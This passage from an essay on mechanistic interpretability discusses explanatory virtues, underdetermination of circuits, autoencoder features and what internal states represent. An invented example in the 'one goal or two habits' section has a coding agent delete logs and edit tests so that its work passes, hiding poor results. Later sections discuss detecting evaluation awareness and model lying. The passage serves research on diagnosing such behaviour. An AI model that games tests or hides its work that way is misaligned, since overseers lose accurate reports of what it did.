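| Unification | $\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(x \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}\right]$ | The same quantity, averaged over the data to expect if $E$ is true |
| Parsimony | Number of entities in $E$ | How many things $E$ posits (fewer is better) |
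| Conciseness | $\lvert E \rvert_B$ | How many bits it takes to state $E$, given $B$ (fewer is better) |
| Fruitfulness | $P(x_{\text{new}} \mid E)$ | How probable $E$ makes observations that nobody had when they devised it |
| Hard-to-varyness | $E$ is a local maximum of $\log P(x \mid E) - k(E)$ | No small edit to $E$ gives a better balance of fit and complexity |

General relativity was fruitful in this sense. Einstein predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and Arthur Eddington observed the effect during an eclipse in 1919.

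The physicist David Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that its details are hard to change while it still accounts for what it explains. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter visits the underworld. Different gods with different quarrels would account for winter equally well. The tilt of the earth's axis is much harder to replace, because each part of that explanation is needed to account for the seasons, and it also implies that Australia has summer when Greece has winter. "The model changed its answer because it wanted to please the user" is closer to the myth if "because it wanted to avoid an argument" would fit the same transcripts.

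Parsimony and conciseness are both measures of simplicity, but they can rank explanations differently. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes an activation with a single feature from a dictionary of a million, and another uses two features from a dictionary of 100. The first description is more parsimonious because it uses fewer active features. But picking one entry out of a million takes about 20 bits, while picking two out of 100 takes about 12, so the second is more concise (ignoring the bits needed to describe the features' strengths and the dictionaries). Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that judging autoencoders by description length rather than the number of active features helped stop them from splitting features unnecessarily.

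An explanation can have several of these virtues and still be bad. A list of every calculation a network performs on an input is perfectly accurate and precise, but it is no simpler than the network and predicts nothing new. Conspiracy theories tie together many facts, but they need a lot of special pleading to explain away contrary evidence. Attributing a hidden goal to a model can have the same problem. If bad behaviour is taken as evidence of the goal and good behaviour as evidence that the model is concealing it, the attribution is compatible with almost anything the model does.

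### What current methods neglect

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess four kinds of method and find that most do well on accuracy and on making testable claims. They find that simplicity, unification, co-explanation and the use of general laws are neglected.

Researchers who trace circuits usually explain one task at a time. They give no particular credit to an explanation that uses the same components for two related tasks, and they have few laws about which circuits to expect. One exception is the induction head, an attention component that helps a model continue repeated patterns, such as predicting "Jordan" after "Michael" when "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier. Models seem to reuse induction heads in many tasks.

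Sparse autoencoders do a little better on co-explanation, because one dictionary has to account for every activation at a layer. But their explanations are easy to vary. Researchers can always enlarge the dictionary or allow more features to be active at once, and some features affect the model's output so little that their strengths can change without making the explanation fit any worse.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi find Compact Proofs the most promising method. It turns an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network achieves at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation lets one prove a higher minimum accuracy with less computation, so the method measures fit and simplicity together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that nobody knew how to get informative results from it for much larger models.

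Attributing a belief or goal to a model appears to provide the unification that these methods lack, because a single state accounts for behaviour across many tasks. This supports the attribution only to the extent that unification counts as evidence.

### One goal or two habits

In an invented example, a coding agent deletes a log file and edits a test so that its program passes, both in the same run. According to the one-goal hypothesis, in half of its runs the agent has the goal of hiding poor work. It does both things when it has the goal and neither when it doesn't. According to the two-habits hypothesis, the agent has two unrelated habits, and each appears in half of its runs.

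Each action has a probability of 0.5 under both hypotheses, so neither action alone favours either hypothesis. Together, the two actions have a probability of 0.5 if there is one goal, and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ if there are two habits. The co-explanation of the one-goal hypothesis is therefore

$$\log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

and that of the two-habits hypothesis is zero. The likelihood ratio is 2 to 1 in favour of one goal.

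Now suppose that, before seeing the run, a researcher considered one goal four times less probable than two habits. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{one goal} \mid x)}{P(\text{two habits} \mid x)} = \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{2}{1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

If one goal and two habits are the only possible explanations, the probability of one goal has risen from 20% to 33%. Two habits are still more likely, even though the single goal is the unifying explanation and fits the evidence better.

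The bit of co-explanation and the likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 are the same evidence in different units, so the researcher should count it only once.

Each further run in which the agent does both things or neither doubles the odds in favor of one goal again, so two more such runs would reverse the conclusion and make one goal twice as probable as two habits. But a single run in which the agent did only one of them would refute the one-goal hypothesis as stated. A defender could revise the hypothesis so that the goal sometimes produces only one of the actions, but it would then fit a wider range of results, and each run with both actions or neither would support it less.

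A more serious limitation is that anything that made the two actions occur together would yield the same bit. For example, half the prompts might ask the agent to tidy the folder and get the tests passing, and the agent might take these instructions too literally. Unification is evidence that the actions have a common cause, but not that the cause is a goal. To test whether the cause is a goal, a researcher could block one way of hiding poor work and see whether the agent finds another.

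The example also helps show which virtues make a hypothesis more probable. Accuracy, which includes co-explanation, does so by Bayes's theorem, but precision alone does not. The one-goal hypothesis was already more precise (−1 bit compared with −2) before anyone ran the agent, and that was no reason to believe in the goal. Precise predictions make a hypothesis more probable only when they succeed, and that benefit is already included in its accuracy.

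Simplicity can make a hypothesis more probable only by raising its prior probability. If each extra bit needed to state a hypothesis halves its prior, the quantity in the formula for hard-to-varyness is, apart from a constant, the logarithm of the product of the prior and the likelihood. Prior odds of 1 to 4 then correspond to two extra bits of complexity, which outweigh the one bit of co-explanation. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi largely refer readers elsewhere for the argument that the virtues indicate truth, and the formula doesn't show that simpler hypotheses about networks deserve higher priors. It also isn't obvious which hypothesis is simpler.

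### Morgan's canon and the chimpanzees

Researchers may disagree about whether it is simpler to attribute two habits or one goal to a system, because habits require less of the system but one goal replaces two habits. Psychologists who study animals have long argued about this. In 1894, C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Many scientists regard this rule, known as Morgan's canon, as a case of Ockham's razor, the general preference for simpler explanations.

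In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, Sober doubts that Morgan's canon, which favors explaining behavior by lower mental faculties, follows from the assumption that higher faculties require lower ones. Suppose that any animal with beliefs about other animals' minds also has simpler beliefs, about things like food. Then an animal can't be more likely to have both kinds than to have at least the simpler kind. But this is true whatever the evidence, and Morgan thought that evidence could sometimes establish a higher faculty. The canon instead requires that, before we observe an animal, it is more likely to have only the simpler beliefs than to have both kinds. We would want evidence for that, as we would for the claim that a basket is more likely to hold exactly one apple than exactly two, and Sober finds none that would support the canon.

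Morgan offered an evolutionary argument for his canon, and Sober once considered the argument a failure. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, judge it more favorably, though they don't set out to defend the canon. The argument assumes that an animal with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage.

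Sober's own proposal is to compare models by how well they can be expected to predict new data. A criterion developed by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike scores a model $M$ as

$$\ln P(\text{data} \mid L(M)) - k$$

where $L(M)$ is the version of the model that fits the data best and $k$ is now the number of adjustable parameters. A model with more parameters usually fits better, but it has to fit enough better to make up for them.

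Sober applies this to experiments by Hare and colleagues in which a subordinate chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food. The subordinate preferred food that an opaque barrier hid from the dominant, but a transparent barrier had no such effect. The subordinate was also more likely to take food if the dominant was absent when the experimenters put it out.

One model has two parameters: the probability that the subordinate takes the food if it believes the dominant saw the food, and the probability if it believes the dominant did not. A model without beliefs about seeing has six, two for each of its separate rules about opaque barriers, transparent barriers and the dominant's presence. The six-parameter model would score better only if it made the data more than $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable. Attributing the higher faculty can therefore be more parsimonious, even though the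 canon favours the lower faculty however many separate rules it takes.

Opponents appeal to parsimony too. *Snipping or Editing?* explains that Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argue that a chimpanzee that reasons about what others see must also have rules about their behaviour. They argue that if those rules are enough to explain what it does, we can drop the reasoning about what others see. Sober's count also depends on assuming that the physical situation settles what the chimpanzee believes, which removes the need to estimate how reliably barriers produce beliefs. Sober sees no other way to make the models testable.

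The canon's critics and defenders are therefore counting different things, and *The Varieties of Parsimony in Psychology* (2016) finds no systematic way to decide between conflicting claims of parsimony. It suggests treating "this model is more parsimonious" as short for "this model is more plausible, given what we already know about the subject".

Simplicity does not settle claims about evaluation awareness either, because the competing accounts are simple in different ways. Suppose a model behaves more cautiously when a prompt contains multiple-choice questions, implausible names or instructions for a grader. Saying that the model believes it is being tested replaces three rules with one state, but adds a kind of state that a purely mechanical account does not need. The mechanical account uses only features and the connections between them, which would presumably make up any belief in the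 model anyway.

Even if the belief account did clearly better than its rivals on Akaike's score, that would be limited evidence for it. The score estimates how well a model will predict, and Sober points out that a model known to be false can sometimes be expected to predict better than one known to be true. Predictive success may satisfy an interpretationist, but a representationalist still needs to know whether the AI system contains the belief.

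### Simple in whose vocabulary

The formula for conciseness includes the background theory $B$ because the length of an explanation depends on the words available. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem with an invented colour, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green".

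*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) argues that scientists can legitimately differ in their estimates of a hypothesis's complexity, but that as evidence accumulates, the gap between hypotheses becomes clear enough for them to agree. However, the evidence for claims about what AI models believe is often a handful of experiments on one model.

"It thinks it is being tested" is a short sentence because English speakers already share a rich theory of thinking. Spelling out that theory in terms of activations, including how beliefs interact with each other and with goals, would take far longer. Likewise, a statement that a numbered feature reduces attention to the right answer is short only for someone who already has the feature dictionary.

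Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, make the cost of this translation explicit. They divide the length of an explanation into two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{rep}} + L_{\text{int}}$$

$L_{\text{rep}}$ is the length of the description of the parts into which researchers divide the network and how those parts connect. $L_{\text{int}}$ is the length of the description needed to match those parts to concepts the interpreter understands, and it varies from person to person. Breaking a network into simpler parts improves the explanation only if it reduces $L_{\text{rep}}$ by at least as much as it increases $L_{\text{int}}$. A division can be mathematically compact even if people cannot name its parts.

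Attributions of beliefs and goals are easy to understand because everyone knows the concepts, but they often leave out any description of the network. "The model wants to hide poor work" explains the mechanism only when someone specifies which internal state is the goal, what activates it and how it leads to each action. A fair comparison with a mechanical account has to include the length of that specification.

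Even $L_{\text{rep}}$ depends on a choice of code. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing one that gives shorter descriptions to structures that people find easier to interpret, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. This suggestion rests on the conjecture that people can understand most of the important things a capable model does. They allow that a researcher may adopt the code hoping that the conjecture is true without believing it. In that case, a short description shows that the network suits the code, but the code's bias toward these structures is not evidence about the network.

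### Whether training favours simple mechanisms

A preference for simple explanations would be justified if training tended to produce simple mechanisms. The best example in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) is a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113. Here numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 55 + 71 is 13.

The network soon got every training example right but did badly on sums it had not seen, which indicates that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking. Researchers who examined the network found that it had learned to represent each number as an angle and to add numbers by combining rotations.

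To see how the change happened, the researchers tested the network at various points in training with either the components that did the rotating or everything else removed. The general method had formed gradually while the network was still relying on memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only later, as training removed the memorised answers. Other researchers have found that a network's measured complexity usually falls during grokking.

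This is good evidence that training can replace a sprawling solution with a compact one. But the networks grokked consistently only when training included weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. They were also tiny, single-layer networks, each trained on one task with an exact rule. Language models learn from text on many subjects, and much of that text follows no compact rule.

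The simplest method for the network may also differ from the simplest method for a person. Most people would do the sum by adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if necessary. The network used sines and cosines at five different frequencies, because any one frequency left too many plausible answers. Someone relying on human ideas of simplicity would have guessed the rule correctly but been wrong about how the network computed it.

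### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz also give the main reason to distrust unified explanations of large models. Little in a language model's design or training limits how many mechanisms it can develop for a task, so it tends to accumulate many and run them in parallel, in what they call a "motley mix".

Anthropic's researchers found that a Claude model adds 36 and 59 by combining one mechanism that estimates the sum at about 92, another that computes that it ends in 5, and another that computes that it ends in 95. Completing "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" involves at least two routes. The words "plays" and "sport" make sports in general more likely, while the name makes basketball much more likely. Besides representing the board, the Othello network has neurons that track how far the game has progressed and make moves that are common at that stage more likely.

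Such mechanisms can conflict. Researchers found a circuit that correctly processes the logical form of syllogisms, yet the model was more likely to reject a valid argument if its premises were absurd, because other mechanisms responded to the content and outweighed the circuit. "The model reasons logically" unifies the model's successes and describes a real circuit, but it is false as a general account of how the model reaches its answers.

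The evidence for a mix goes beyond individual examples. Merullo and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Queloz describe, measured how much small changes to different weights increased a model's errors across many inputs, then removed the components that mattered little on average. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it kept most of its ability to reason logically. It apparently combined machinery used across many inputs with a large stock of special-purpose machinery.

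This evidence affects the priors in the coding agent example. If large models usually do things in several ways, the hypothesis that exactly one state produces a range of behaviour should start with a low probability, however elegant it is. Morgan's evolutionary argument also doesn't apply well to AI models. Training may add a mechanism only if it reduces error, but a second mechanism can do that whenever the first is imperfect. Weight decay works against extra mechanisms, though evidently not strongly enough to leave large models with one per task.

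Some models do contain unified mechanisms, such as induction heads and the rotation circuit. Simplicity therefore deserves some weight when researchers know that a compact rule would solve the task, and that training favors such a rule and has run long enough for the model to learn it. It deserves much less when the task is open-ended, as it usually is when people attribute beliefs and goals to models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly accepts simplicity as a legitimate assumption for narrowing down candidate explanations, but warns that several incompatible circuits may remain.

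### Simple behaviour from a complicated mechanism

A short description of what a model does can be true even if the model does it in a complicated way. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer.

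"It adds modulo 113" describes the behaviour of the network that combines rotations. The description would be just as accurate for a network that had memorised all 12,769 possible sums, so its simplicity is no evidence of which mechanism a network uses.

An interpretationist can accept "the agent wants to hide poor work" as a good summary of behaviour even if dozens of heuristics produce that behaviour. The number of heuristics matters to an interpretationist mainly because their combined behaviour may fit the goal on familiar tasks but not on unfamiliar ones. New situations therefore test the attribution better than more examples of the same kind.

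A representationalist needs a simple mechanism, or at least a single state that explains most of the behavior. For the coding agent, the researcher would look for a state that is active in runs where the agent both deletes logs and edits tests, and then ablate it. If one goal is responsible, both actions should stop. If the agent has two separate habits, it should be possible to suppress either one without affecting the other. Ablation might also make both actions somewhat rarer without eliminating either, as one would expect if a mix of different mechanisms produced them. The state would then contribute to both actions, but it would not be the single explanation that made attributing a goal attractive.

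## When the same evidence fits incompatible explanations

Suppose ablating one internal state makes a coding agent delete fewer logs and edit fewer tests. The state could be a goal of hiding poor work or a tendency to take instructions too literally. These incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

Many such ties are temporary, and another experiment could resolve them. For example, a researcher could give the agent a task in which hiding poor work means disobeying a literal instruction, and the two hypotheses would then predict different behaviour. Other ties would remain after any experiment, so researchers would need to change what they claim. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in Lagrange's way or Hamilton's. The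 two formulations posit different underlying entities but predict exactly the same results.

### Why full access does not settle the matter

Interpretability researchers can read every weight and activation in a network, but to claim that "the model believes it is being tested," they have to decide which of these numbers belong together and what each group represents. Two researchers can agree on every number and still make these decisions differently, so they may disagree about what the model believes.

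*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network small enough to check by hand. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes each copy it, and the output $Y$ is 1 if either node is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

To find out which part of the network produces the output, researchers often set everything outside a proposed circuit to zero and check that the output stays the same. Nodes $A$ and $B$ each pass this test alone, and they also pass it together. Preferring the smallest circuit makes things worse, because it rules out the pair but gives no reason to choose between $A$ and $B$, which are interchangeable.

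One more experiment distinguishes the candidate circuits. If a researcher sets $A$ to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, but the circuit containing only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit containing only $A$ in the same way. Only the circuit containing both fits these results, so the one rejected as less simple was correct. The researchers already knew the wiring, but they had not run a test for which the candidate explanations predicted different results.

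Statisticians call an answer identifiable if unlimited evidence of the permitted kind would single it out. This network's circuit is not identifiable from the first test, no matter how often researchers repeat it, but it is identifiable once they can also set individual nodes by hand.

### The group-composition dispute

Two teams reached incompatible conclusions about networks far simpler than a language model. The networks had one hidden layer, and mathematicians have understood their task for more than a century. The task was to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Five cards can be reordered in 120 ways, and doing one reordering after another always has the same effect as some single reordering. The networks received two reorderings and had to name the single one with the same effect.

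Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign each shuffle $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$ so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them in the hidden layer, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

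where $c^{-1}$ is the shuffle that undoes $c$ and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. The rotations that networks learn to use for addition modulo 113 are a special case of this method.

A lot of evidence supported this account. Scores computed from just two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the main network's outputs, and removing the rest did no harm. The numbers that the network stored for each shuffle varied in only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, exactly as those two sets of matrices require. Chughtai and colleagues also extracted the matrix products from the hidden layer. Ablating the parts that should matter under this account destroyed the network's performance, but ablating the parts that should be noise did not.

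Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same design on the same task and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case involving single numbers. They concluded that each neuron checks a simple fact about the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves the bottom card to the top. A neuron that checks this fact receives two numbers. One depends on where the first shuffle puts the bottom card, and the other depends on which place the second shuffle takes its top card from. The numbers cancel out exactly when the two places are the same. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pairing of a card with a destination, are enough to identify any shuffle. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles for which one of these facts is true a coset.

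Stander and colleagues tested the coset account on 128 networks. The account implies that a neuron's two inputs must have opposite signs, but that either can be positive. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed both signs and fell to 0% when they reversed only one. The account also implies that a neuron loses information because these networks replace negative sums with zero. When the researchers made negative sums positive instead, the average error measure fell from about 2 in a million to less than 1 in a trillion. They saw no reason to expect this if the networks were multiplying matrices. They also argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits the coset account as well. For example, they proved that scores based on how many cosets two shuffles share correlate with the scores from the matrices.

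Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. The network learns a small set of points, which the matrices only rearrange, as a shuffle rearranges cards. In networks trained on shuffles of four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. A neuron has both of the properties that the earlier teams reported if and only if it uses such a set of points.

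Wu and colleagues compared the accounts using Compact Proofs, the method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour, by checking what minimum accuracy they could prove from each one. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it would take to try every input. The coset account gave no guarantee for any network, and the matrix account gave no useful one because it does not specify how the hidden layer carries out the multiplication. The new account also explains why networks learn one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues calculated that the common set needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

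The tie is therefore only partly resolved. The new account also yielded no guarantee for roughly half the networks, and many of these turned out to depart from it. A failed proof is also weak evidence against an explanation, since the program may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Most worryingly, when Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network to which the coset account cannot apply, the results went in the same direction. A network that works differently can therefore pass what had looked like a severe test of the coset account.

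### Counting the explanations that fit

Méloux and colleagues wanted to know how many explanations of one network would pass the field's usual tests, so they used networks small enough that they could test nearly every explanation. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be broken into simple logical steps in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

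The researchers looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, consistent with its activations and with the steps before it. The average circuit had about 536 such interpretations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that might carry out each step. To test a match, they patched the activations for a step from one run into another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The proportion of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

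As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. No network had only one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

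These totals exaggerate the problem somewhat, because circuits count as different explanations even when they differ by a single connection or run the same algorithm in different places. One connection wouldn't change anyone's mind about what a model believes. The more troubling result is that two different algorithms both got perfect scores on a test based on interventions. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may not have this problem, but say that anyone who thinks so has to show why it would disappear. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

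### Mappings that can match anything

To say that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, almost any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer retains enough information to tell any two inputs apart, and that every possible output can be produced by some setting of each layer's activations. Both assumptions seem approximately true of language models.

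If a layer still contains all the information in the input, a complicated enough mapping between its activations and an algorithm's variables can calculate the algorithm's intermediate steps itself, then adjust the activations so that the network gives the output the algorithm requires.

A proof that such a mapping exists does not show that anyone could find it, or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained mappings and tested them on examples they had held back. In one task, the model completes a sentence that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone. The correct completion is "Juana". The candidate algorithm records which name appears again and answers with the other. With a complicated mapping, language models with random weights matched this algorithm with an interchange intervention accuracy of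 100%, even though they cannot do the task.

Linear mappings, which can only rotate the activations, gave much more plausible results. They came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own performance. In a small network trained on a different task, linear mappings matched the algorithm well in the early layers and poorly in the third, whereas complicated mappings matched it almost perfectly in all of them. A claim that a model computes something in a particular layer can therefore depend on the researcher's choice of mapping.

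### Features that depend on the random seed

Many attributions begin with a feature from a sparse autoencoder, so it matters whether another autoencoder would find the same feature. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an autoencoder as identifiable if separate training runs, even with infinite data, produce approximately the same features, ignoring their order and sign.

Current autoencoders often learn different features when trained twice on the same model and data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. For the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of about 131,000 features matched. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% of about 33,000 matched. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one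 of them appeared in none of the others. Many of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted fairly well where it would be active. Features that recurred in more runs tended to have better labels, but a clear label does not guarantee that a second run would find the feature.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, since two dictionaries can each contain real features that the other lacks. In other cases the dictionaries describe the same thing in different ways, like two maps of one city with grids drawn at different angles. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, after training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The features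 that rarely reappeared still occupied much the same region of the activation space from run to run, but each autoencoder divided that region differently.

Removing the unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, and the unstable features more often responded to superficial things such as fragments of words. This is reassuring for anyone who bases an attribution on a stable feature, but researchers have to train more autoencoders to find out whether a feature is stable.

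### What a state is about

People who agree on which state matters and what it does can still disagree about its content. Suppose a direction in a model's activations separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain", and does the same for thousands of similar pairs. It may stand for "true" or, as Herrmann and Levinstein warn, for something like "widely believed". It may also stand for "would be asserted here", since a writer would normally assert the true sentence of each pair in that kind of text. These interpretations make different predictions about less ordinary sentences.

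| Sentence and setting | If the state means "true" | If it means "widely believed" | If it means "would be asserted here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", in an encyclopedia | High | High | High |
| "People use only 10% of their brains", in a neurology textbook | Low | High | Low |
| A correct but little-known result, in a chemistry paper | High | Low | High |
| "The earth is flat", in a flat-earth pamphlet | Low | Low | High |

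The last three rows might not settle which explanation is right, because a high reading for the sentence about brains is ambiguous. The state may mean "widely believed", or it may mean "true" in a model that shares the popular misconception. Davidson described the same problem for someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. What the speaker says depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, so the interpreter can't work out either without assuming something about the other. He proposed assuming that the speaker is mostly right, much as Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition does for models. Here, the researcher would first need independent evidence that the model knows the claim about brains is false, such as sound advice to a patient that depends on knowing this.

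W. V. O. Quine thought that sometimes no evidence can decide between incompatible explanations. In his best-known example, a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing can't settle the matter, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at one of its parts and stages. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as before won't settle it either, because the linguist could translate the speaker's word for "same" to fit any of these meanings. Quine concluded that even all the physical facts about the speaker would leave several translations equally good, and that there is no further fact about which is right. If he was right, complete access to a model's activations won't be enough to determine the content of its states.

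Many philosophers reject Quine's conclusion, and it may not matter to researchers even if it is correct. Davidson compared the indeterminacy that remains after all the evidence is in to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, where different numbers record the same temperature. Saying that a model's internal state means "this is true" and saying that it means "a perfectly informed and honest speaker would say this" may likewise be two ways of describing the same facts. But "true" and "widely believed" are not interchangeable in this way, because some widely believed claims about brains are false. A model that repeats a claim it takes to be widely believed but false is deceiving people in a way that a model with a mistaken belief is not.

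Interventions can distinguish interpretations that imply different effects. Suppose a model is planning a route for a heavy truck, and a researcher changes an internal state so that its value for "this bridge can carry 20 tonnes" is high instead of low. If a high value means "true", the model should now send the truck over the bridge. If it means "widely believed", the route should stay the same, but the model's answer about what local drivers think should change. The prediction about the route also assumes that the model is trying to find a safe one, so the experiment tests an interpretation of the state together with an assumption about the model's goal. No intervention can distinguish interpretations that imply the same effects in every case, as "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" may.

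### Responses to a tie

When rival explanations are specific enough to predict different results, researchers should, where possible, design an experiment to distinguish them. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows, adding a new kind of intervention can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. The right intervention was obvious in the network with two copies of its input, but a large model may have backup mechanisms that operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them. Researchers also need to check that a wrong explanation would fail the experiment. Stander and colleagues could have discovered that a wrong explanation could pass theirs by trying the experiment on a network known to work differently, as Wu and colleagues later did.

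Researchers who can't tell which of several rival explanations is correct can claim only what all of them imply. In the group-composition dispute, a cautious reader in 2023 would have been right to accept both teams' descriptions of individual neurons while suspending judgement about the algorithm. But the shared claim may be too weak to be useful. The region that Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable features occupy is reproducible, but by their measure it has about 60% as many dimensions as the whole activation space, so placing something within it rules out little. Likewise, "the model has a state that is high for well-known facts" is a safe claim, but nobody could use it to show that the model lied.

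The natural response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to restrict the allowed mappings, usually to linear ones. There is some independent reason to do this, since each component of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives and so can use linearly encoded information immediately. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a large pretrained language model encodes a causally relevant variable non-linearly. But it also describes small networks that do encode information non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that other networks do too. A restriction to linear mappings would miss such information. The claim must also include the restriction, so "the model computes this in layer 3" should read "the model computes this in layer 3, if it encodes it linearly". The restriction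 is still reasonable, because without it the method finds algorithms in random networks.

Explanatory virtues such as simplicity are of limited help. Simplicity gave no basis for choosing between the two copies of the input, and judging by it meant rejecting the correct circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained even when they preferred the sparsest circuits, and they doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation. These virtues do help when there is separate evidence that training favours the simpler mechanism, or when one explanation turns out to fit better. Wu and colleagues' account was more elegant than its rivals, but it was preferable mainly because it fit better, guaranteeing accuracies that the others could not.

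The remaining option is to accept that the attribution is indeterminate. This is sensible when the competing explanations agree on everything the attribution will be used for. If two explanations predict a model's refusals equally well, an engineer who only wants to predict refusals can use either, and an interpretationist may say that there is nothing more to know. But explanations that agree on every case so far can disagree on new ones, and safety researchers often worry most about unusual cases. Accepting indeterminacy is therefore a bad response when a practical experiment would distinguish the explanations. It also means giving up any conclusion that depends on the difference between them. If nothing favours "true" over "widely believed", nobody can say that the model asserted something it believed to be false.

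### Reporting a tie

Researchers who can't yet choose between explanations should say so rather than pick one. They should name the explanations, state the evidence that fits all of them, and describe a test that would distinguish them. If no such test is known, they should say whether the explanations make the same predictions in every case or whether nobody has found the right experiment yet.

Heidari and colleagues' probe for evaluation awareness separates benchmark questions from real conversations, and steering along its direction makes models talk about tests. These two findings are the main evidence for what the direction stands for, and they fit at least three rival claims: that the model is being evaluated, that the text is written like an exam, or that the text is about evaluation.

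Three new kinds of prompt would separate these explanations. The first is an exam-style homework question from someone who is clearly a real student. The second is a casual conversation in which the model opens a file and learns that a grader will score its replies. The third is a discussion with a colleague about how to design evaluations. If the direction stands for being evaluated, only the casual conversation should produce a strong reading. If it stands for exam style, only the homework question should. If it stands for the subject of evaluation, only the casual conversation and the discussion should.

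## Whether internal truth signals are beliefs

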